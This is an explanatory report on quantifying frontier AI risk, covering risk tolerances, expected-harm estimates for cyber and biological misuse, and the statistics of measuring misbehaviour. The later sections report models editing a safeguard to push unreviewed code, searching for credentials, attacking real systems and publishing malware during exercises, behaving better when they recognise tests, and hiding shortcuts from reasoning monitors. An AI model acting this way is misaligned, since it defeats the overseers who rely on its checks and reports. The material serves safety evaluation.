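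Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for a single decision. If a dangerous model is already free to download, withholding a similar one may prevent little harm. But judging each decision by its marginal risk can't limit the total risk, which is what matters to the people exposed to it. A regulator could cap the total and give each developer a share. If the cap were one in a million per year and ten developers had equal shares, each could add one in ten million per year, and one developer's reckless release would not increase the others' allowances.

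### Objections and replies

A regulator can set a ceiling on risk without pricing every benefit. HSE treats its upper limit mainly as a matter of fairness to the people exposed, and weighs costs against benefits mostly below that limit. Expected benefits still influence where a regulator puts the ceiling, and critics can object that nobody agrees on which benefits to count. Shipping regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of AI's value, such as fundamental scientific advances. AI companies already weigh benefits against risk whenever they release a model, usually without saying so.

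One argument for zero tolerance is that some harm is irreversible. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save the passenger and two family members five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Waymo could also correct its software after each incident, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Some campaigners therefore want absolute prohibitions, which Jackson and colleagues trace to treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

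However, most people would take the same taxi over a closed bridge if the risk were perhaps one in ten million. Häggström's example shows that 1% is far too high for a small benefit, but not that every risk is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger safety margins for more consequential and irreversible harms, and a regulator could also choose a steeper slope. A limit of zero would amount to a ban, because no developer can prove that a probability is zero.

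The taxi passengers could refuse, but most people exposed to AI risk never agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell compared the AI race to Russian roulette. Governments already set stricter limits for imposed risks. HSE's maximum for the public is ten times stricter than its maximum for workers, who accept some danger as part of a job. Elected representatives can also decide on people's behalf, as British ministers did for Canvey Island. But a national government has no mandate to accept a risk for the rest of the world, so a tolerance for a global catastrophe would need international agreement to have similar legitimacy.

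Another objection is that a precise number would hide how little anyone knows. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) shows how widely experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe vary. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and that any estimate is a wild guess. The estimates also refer to different events, since some experts count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

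Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reply that sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess. Developers can give a wide range and update it as they learn more. A rough estimate is enough when it is far from the limit. If the head of a company believes the annual risk of extinction is 0.4%, that estimate would have to be at least 400,000 times too high for the risk to meet Russell's looser limit. But when plausible estimates fall on both sides of a limit, they can't settle the decision, and the regulator has to say in advance who bears the burden of proof.

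The last problem is that AI companies set their own thresholds. Collman and colleagues, in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI, think an honest risk estimate would discourage investors and invite regulation. Companies therefore have a reason not to publish one. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are also the most legitimate choice to set thresholds for AI, but encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds until regulators act. According to NDTV, Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence. A common limit would also help companies that want to be careful. Fortune reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't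 do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

A regulator would still need information from the companies to check their estimates, and enough expertise to challenge them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator may have to produce its own estimates.

### What companies say they would accept

Companies have said little about the risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No developer combined a severity with a probability or documented how it had arrived at its tolerance, and hardly any had sought outside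 guidance or public input.

Some frameworks specify how much harm would be too much. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds because it considered them exploratory. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said the company might reduce its safeguards if a rival built an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

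Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan for estimating it. Both reviews cover only published documents, so they would miss any limit a company keeps private. Some of the frameworks have changed since, though Anthropic's still sets no limit on residual risk.

The omission has legal consequences. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A promise only to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to enforce than a published maximum probability of catastrophe.

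## Estimating expected harm from misuse

To enforce a maximum risk, a regulator needs an estimate of the risk a model carries. For misuse, the usual measure is expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success, summed over the ways harm can occur. An assessor estimates expected harm with and without the model, and the difference is the model's marginal risk.

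### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who have little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of a model's capability, such as benchmark scores.
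5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

A scenario consists of a type of attacker, a target and a method. In cybersecurity, standard lists of these produce 560 combinations, many of which make little sense, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence ministry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by states.

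They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI can both attract newcomers and speed up existing criminals. This example uses invented values:

| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
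| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $252 million |

The model adds $152 million a year in expected harm. No factor rises by more than 40%, but the total is two and a half times as high. An assessor who looked only at the probability of success would have found an increase of $40 million.

Most attacks have several steps that must all succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. Raising each step to 90% raises the total to 59%. When attackers have a choice of routes, only one has to work, so two independent routes with chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 44%.

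### Asking experts for estimates

The baseline estimates, without AI, come from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. These sources are patchy because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline to become harder to observe as criminals build AI into their ordinary work.

No comparable data show how much a model with a given benchmark score helps an attacker, so Murray and colleagues ask people who know both AI and the field in question. In a typical question, the expert supposes that a certain benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to complete one step of an attack. The expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Assessors can then use a new model's benchmark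 score to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

For each question, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts first work alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers. A computer simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times across all the experts, which produces a range of expected damage instead of a single figure.

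The procedure takes a lot of work. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts can also give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure.

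Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. A limit on expected harm would be hard to enforce if the choice of estimator could change the estimate that much.

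The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so other experts can say which ones they dispute, which is harder when a company says only that its model doesn't "significantly" help attackers.

The method may also miss the worst cases, because experts estimate average damage and find extreme events hard to imagine. Suppose 99 out of 100 attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who has seen only ordinary attacks would estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

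### Matching safeguards to capabilities

A developer can also use an estimate of expected harm to work out how strong its safeguards need to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) pairs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark, measures how dangerous the model could be. A key control indicator, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around the safeguards, measures how well the safeguards work.

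The two indicators and the tolerated risk are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer tolerates a 1% chance per year that its model causes $500 million in economic damage. If the model scores 60% on the benchmark, the developer must meet a specified level of security against model theft. A higher score would require a higher level, and a developer that couldn't reach the required level would have to pause development.

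Unlike the capability thresholds companies use now, this method derives the safeguard from a stated tolerance, so an auditor can check whether the safeguard is strong enough. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't yet establish such links reliably, since each one depends on a risk model like the one for ransomware. For the most capable models, they also want evidence that the model won't cause harm on its own, and say that as of early 2025 nobody had shown how to provide strong evidence of this.

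### A worked estimate for cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July, use expected harm to compare the thresholds of different companies. For each type of attack, they define the harm that AI adds as

N₁ · P₁ · h₁ − N₀ · P₀ · h₀,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 without. They sum the results over ten types of attack, then multiply by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, 2 for a model that anyone can download and modify, and close to 0 for a model that stays inside the company.

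The baseline is $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced this estimate by scaling up British and American victim surveys, and also used cybersecurity spending as a guide. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

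They then estimate the harm added by public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026:

| Type of attack | Harm without AI, per year | Harm added by AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
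| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks | $90 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Only the figure for large firms draws directly on a test of the model. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. With so few runs, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, at 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. The results don't establish that Mythos Preview is better at the task, since a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two models were equally good.

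Anterola and colleagues use the 60% completion rate as the probability that an AI-assisted attack on a large firm succeeds. Using the ends of the interval instead would give totals of $58 billion and $76 billion. A more serious concern is that the simulated network may not resemble a real company's. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same probability step by step, using figures from the ransomware study, and get 8.4%, about a seventh as high. They do not resolve this discrepancy.

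Even if the model never completed the test network, the estimated total would still be about $50 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Anterola and colleagues chose the extra attempts and higher success rates for these crimes as assumptions to illustrate the method. They did the same for all the exposure factors and for the division of the baseline among the ten types of attack, adjusting the amounts to add up to $500 billion.

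Some of these choices make the estimate too high and others too low. The calculation leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, which may be greatest against mass phishing. But even if better defences cancelled all the added harm in the first two rows, more than $18 billion would remain. The estimate is too low in that the table counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. If existing criminals also reached the higher success rates assumed for those attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

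### How far safeguards would have to cut exposure

Anterola and colleagues compare the $67.9 billion total with $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. To bring the total down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access allows. This limit is a control indicator of the kind Campos and colleagues propose. An auditor could test whether safeguards meet it by measuring how often banned users get accounts, how often they get around refusals and how well the company protects the model from theft.

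The 1.5% target depends on the baseline. It would be 7.4% with a baseline of $100 billion and 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion. The comparison is also inexact because SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up the damage from millions of mostly small crimes over a year.

Anterola and colleagues therefore conclude firmly only that unrestricted public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year at any baseline in the interval. At the lowest baseline, the added harm is $13.6 billion a year, so even then the assumptions about AI's effect would have to be nearly 14 times too high for the conclusion to be wrong. Whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough depends on exposure factors that nobody has measured.

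They also propose a series of capability thresholds that all companies could share. A model reaches the lowest threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate on the test network is above zero. With an exact interval, one completed run is always enough. A model with no completions in ten runs stays below the threshold, although its true completion rate could be as high as 26% by the zero-event bound. It might also succeed with a larger computing budget, so the proposal fixes the budget in advance.

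GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both passed this rung in April 2026. Newer models have gone well beyond it. In December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The rung was meant to mark the arrival of a new capability, and it no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. Anterola and colleagues justify the rung without the dollar estimate, so errors in the estimate wouldn't invalidate it.

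### Why biology has no comparable figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before reaching a numerical estimate. In cybercrime, investigators can count attacks, observe how often they succeed and add up the losses. The number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but they have no record of past attacks to correct them with.

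Tests of AI models cover only parts of the path to harm. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of planning and background knowledge. The later stages depend on materials and practical skill, and few tests measure how much AI helps with those stages. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole path, leaves room for models to score higher and has support from several organisations.

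The physical stages limit what information alone can achieve. Suppose, with invented values, that a novice has an 80% chance of planning an attack correctly and a one-in-1,000 chance of completing the physical stages. Perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance of success from 0.08% to 0.1%. But if the novice started with only a 10% chance of planning correctly, the same advice would raise the overall chance tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The chance would still be small, but a tenfold increase matters for an attack that could kill thousands of people. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening the physical barriers.

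Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole path. Participants' scores for written laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling the company had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also give less help if it detects that it is being tested.

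The most useful evidence would come from experiments that measure what people can do in a laboratory with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

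This experiment measures P₁ and P₀ directly instead of inferring them from a benchmark. But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard approximation, the true effect of AI could be anything from a reduction of more than three-quarters to nearly a tripling. A trial would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Even a larger trial with current models would not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

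Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a future biological threshold would need. Experts would estimate the effect of AI at each stage, which they haven't yet done, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model might cross the threshold if, for example, it doubled the chance of a successful attack and the increase came mainly from the physical stages.

### Attackers learn and traffic doesn't

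The formula for misuse resembles the one in ISO 21448: both multiply how often something dangerous starts by the chance that it ends in harm. The evidence for each factor is very different:

| Factor | Needless braking by a car | Misuse of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Testers can count it on the road | Attackers decide how often to try and hide many attempts |
| Chance of harm | Accident records show how often drivers behind fail to stop | Both attackers and defenders change their methods |
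| Harm per event | Crash data link impact speed to injury | Losses range from a stolen password to mass deaths without precedent |

The zero-event bound assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate. An attacker who learns breaks both assumptions by looking for a weakness and choosing when to use it, whereas ice falls from a lorry whether or not the car behind has a weak sensor.

Suppose a company's safeguards stop all but 100 of a million harmful requests in a year, a failure rate of one in 10,000. Then one user finds a reliable way past them and shares it with a group that makes 10,000 harmful requests the following week. Nearly all of these succeed. The company measured its failure rate accurately, but on attackers who didn't yet know this method.

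The factors also influence one another. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, crime becomes more profitable and may attract twice as many criminals, which would quadruple the harm. Murray and colleagues omit this connection to keep the calculation manageable. With ten factors, an assessor would have to consider 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume the factors are independent. Anterola and colleagues point out that when AI agents can carry out attacks by themselves, the number of attempts may depend more on what the AI can do than on the number of criminals.

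An estimate can also become too high as defenders adapt, for example when companies repair their software or the police arrest gangs. The cyber scenarios assume fixed defences, and Murray and colleagues expect risk models to need constant revision. Agent-based simulations, in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, might capture some of this adaptation, but they require even more numbers that nobody has measured.

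Jackson and colleagues add that a sum over selected scenarios may be only a lower bound on total risk because it omits unlisted scenarios, just as a sum over known triggering conditions omits unknown ones. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a risk limit, but not that it stays within the limit.

Developers can still use estimates to choose safeguards. Two risk models may give different estimates of the total damage but both predict that identity checks would prevent more harm than stricter refusals. Showing that an AI model's risk is below a set maximum, however, requires an upper bound on that risk, which would have to include attacks that nobody has thought of.

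### A single fault can expose every user

A company that runs a model on its own servers usually uses the same safeguard software for all the model's users. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a past gap in its classifiers. A fault of this kind can affect many users at once, much as a faulty update affects every car in a robotaxi fleet.

Under the 1.5% target, a company would have little time to notice and fix a failed safeguard. Suppose its safeguards block every dangerous request except during one fault, which leaves all users unprotected. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the fault can last a little over five days before average exposure exceeds 1.5%. If attackers discover the fault and make ten times as many attempts while it lasts, the limit falls to about half a day.

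Waymo completed its update eight weeks after the first known school-bus case. A classifier fault lasting eight weeks would bring average exposure for the year to 15%, even if the safeguards worked perfectly the rest of the time. By Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, this would add about $10 billion in cybercrime.

An average over the year is of little use for biological weapons, because a fault in the classifier only has to last until one capable person gets the help they need. That person still has that help after the classifier is repaired.

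## Estimating how often a model misbehaves

A developer can try to measure misalignment directly because, unlike misuse, it doesn't depend on what attackers decide to do. The developer gives the model many tasks, counts how often it does something it shouldn't, and uses the result to predict how it will behave for customers. Developers can also estimate how often a model will answer dangerous requests, provided the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send.

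### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose a model commits no bad act in a million representative tests. The zero-event bound then puts its rate of bad acts below about three per million, with 95% confidence. If customers use the model a billion times a day, it could commit up to about 3,000 bad acts a day. The developer would need about three billion tests without a bad act to show, with the same confidence, that the model commits fewer than one a day on average.

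Customers might tolerate a model that exaggerates 3,000 claims a day, but not one that deletes 3,000 databases a day. Testing cannot establish a low enough bound for catastrophes. Showing that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in ten million years would take 30 million years' worth of use without one, or about 10¹⁹ tests at a billion uses a day.

Even the bound of three per million holds only if the tests are independent. A developer might reach a million tests by running 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If one prompt in 10,000 always leads to a bad act, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 prompts include none of these. The million tests would then show no bad acts, although the true rate is 100 per million.

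The estimate also depends on detecting the bad acts, and developers usually have another AI model grade the results. If the grader misses half of the bad acts, finding none supports an upper limit no lower than six per million.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the test tasks match real ones, because small differences can greatly change the rate of misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. One sentence in the instructions changed the rate by a factor of 30. To predict the rate for customers, a tester would have to know how often customers leave that sentence out.

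### Extrapolating to failures that no test has produced

Researchers studied rare machine learning failures before chatbots became common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 work by Uesato and colleagues on autonomous driving and 2019 work by Webb and colleagues on image recognition. In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a language model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) in response to artificial prompts. Jones and colleagues extended the idea to broader behaviours, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical.

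The method of Jones and colleagues relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. A query that the model nearly always refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. It shows how close each unsuccessful query came to getting a harmful answer.

The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
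2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
3. Extend the line to a larger n. The score that one query in n reaches is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and the matching probability is Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics behind the near-miss method for cars, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, meaning that the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives a p of about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000, and repeating the step gives 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. The developer can therefore learn that a harmful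 answer is becoming more likely before seeing one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against results from much larger sets. They also compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

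| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a chosen level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, forecast from 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. For safety, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

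Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key ingredient, Jones and colleagues had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the highest p was only 0.17 powers of ten.

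They also forecast how many sets of standing instructions would lead a model to choose misaligned answers. They wrote 100,000 sets, such as one telling the model to act as a health assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

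No forecast covered a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a million-fold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but haven't checked. They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers adapt their queries. And as with near misses on the road, some failures happen without warning. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, similar queries without that phrase may not reveal the problem.

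### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from what users have already asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader counts how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic to see whether the forecasts were right.

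Across several GPT-5 models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For forbidden content, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven.

In the most careful check, on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer for eight. So the simulation helps most when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

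The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real system, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

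Outsiders can use the method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A regulator could therefore make a rough check without access to a company's private data, at least for chatbots.

Rare failures remain a problem because a simulation of a million conversations has only a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. If failures happened only in an identifiable type of conversation that makes up one in 1,000, a million tests of that type without a failure would put an upper bound of three per billion on the overall failure rate. But the developer would have to show that the other 999 are safe, and a new ability could create risks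 that don't appear in any earlier conversation.

### Astra on 54,218 coding tasks

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using its employees' past work in Codex, its coding agent. A coding agent can delete files and send data, so running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Another language model therefore simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. When a judge model was given a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

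Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the last step of the same 54,218 tasks. A monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour in each result from 0 to 4. Low grades usually involve behaviour such as overstating success. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Grade 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

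| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning mentions the possibility of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one severity-3 case, an employee asked for urgent changes to go live from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer.

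The fall from 73 severe cases to 34 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The zeros are weaker evidence, because the zero-event bound shows only that Astra's rate of severity-4 behaviour on such tasks is below about one in 18,000. At 100,000 tasks a day, a rate close to that limit would still produce more than five cases a day.

Both columns come from simulations, so the table compares Astra with Sol but doesn't show how accurately OpenAI predicted Astra's behaviour in real use. There is some evidence that the method works for coding, because when Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were similar to the real ones. But OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers have different tasks.

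### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so measuring how often it misbehaves can change the rate. Road hazards such as black ice don't pose this problem, because the ice is equally slippery for a test car and a customer's car.

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. During tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's own reasoning showed awareness of a test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

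Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. A million clean tests then provide only as much evidence as 10,000 tests it doesn't recognise, and the bound rises from three per million to 300 per million. If the model recognises every test, clean results provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, however many tests are run.

Replaying real conversations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more than three times as often as Sol's. OpenAI checked whether this explained Astra's better results by excluding tasks in which either model mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe cases than Sol. That is reassuring, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% to 51%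 of its Astra samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one to enter a security company's database.

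Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model called the situation fake.

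### Fewer visible signs, more hidden shortcuts

Counting also fails if a model keeps misbehaving but stops showing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accident of this kind in a small training run, which did not produce any model that Google released. Developers often penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In this run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

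Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

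Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, matching the increase in signs of shortcuts in its solutions. It would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 800 at the end, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 460. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a drop of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

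Astra's apparent improvement over Sol also calls for caution, because the comparison assumes that OpenAI's monitor works equally well on both models. The monitor judged the coding tasks by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all the improvement would disappear. Nobody has reported such a large difference in detection for these tasks, and many severe actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

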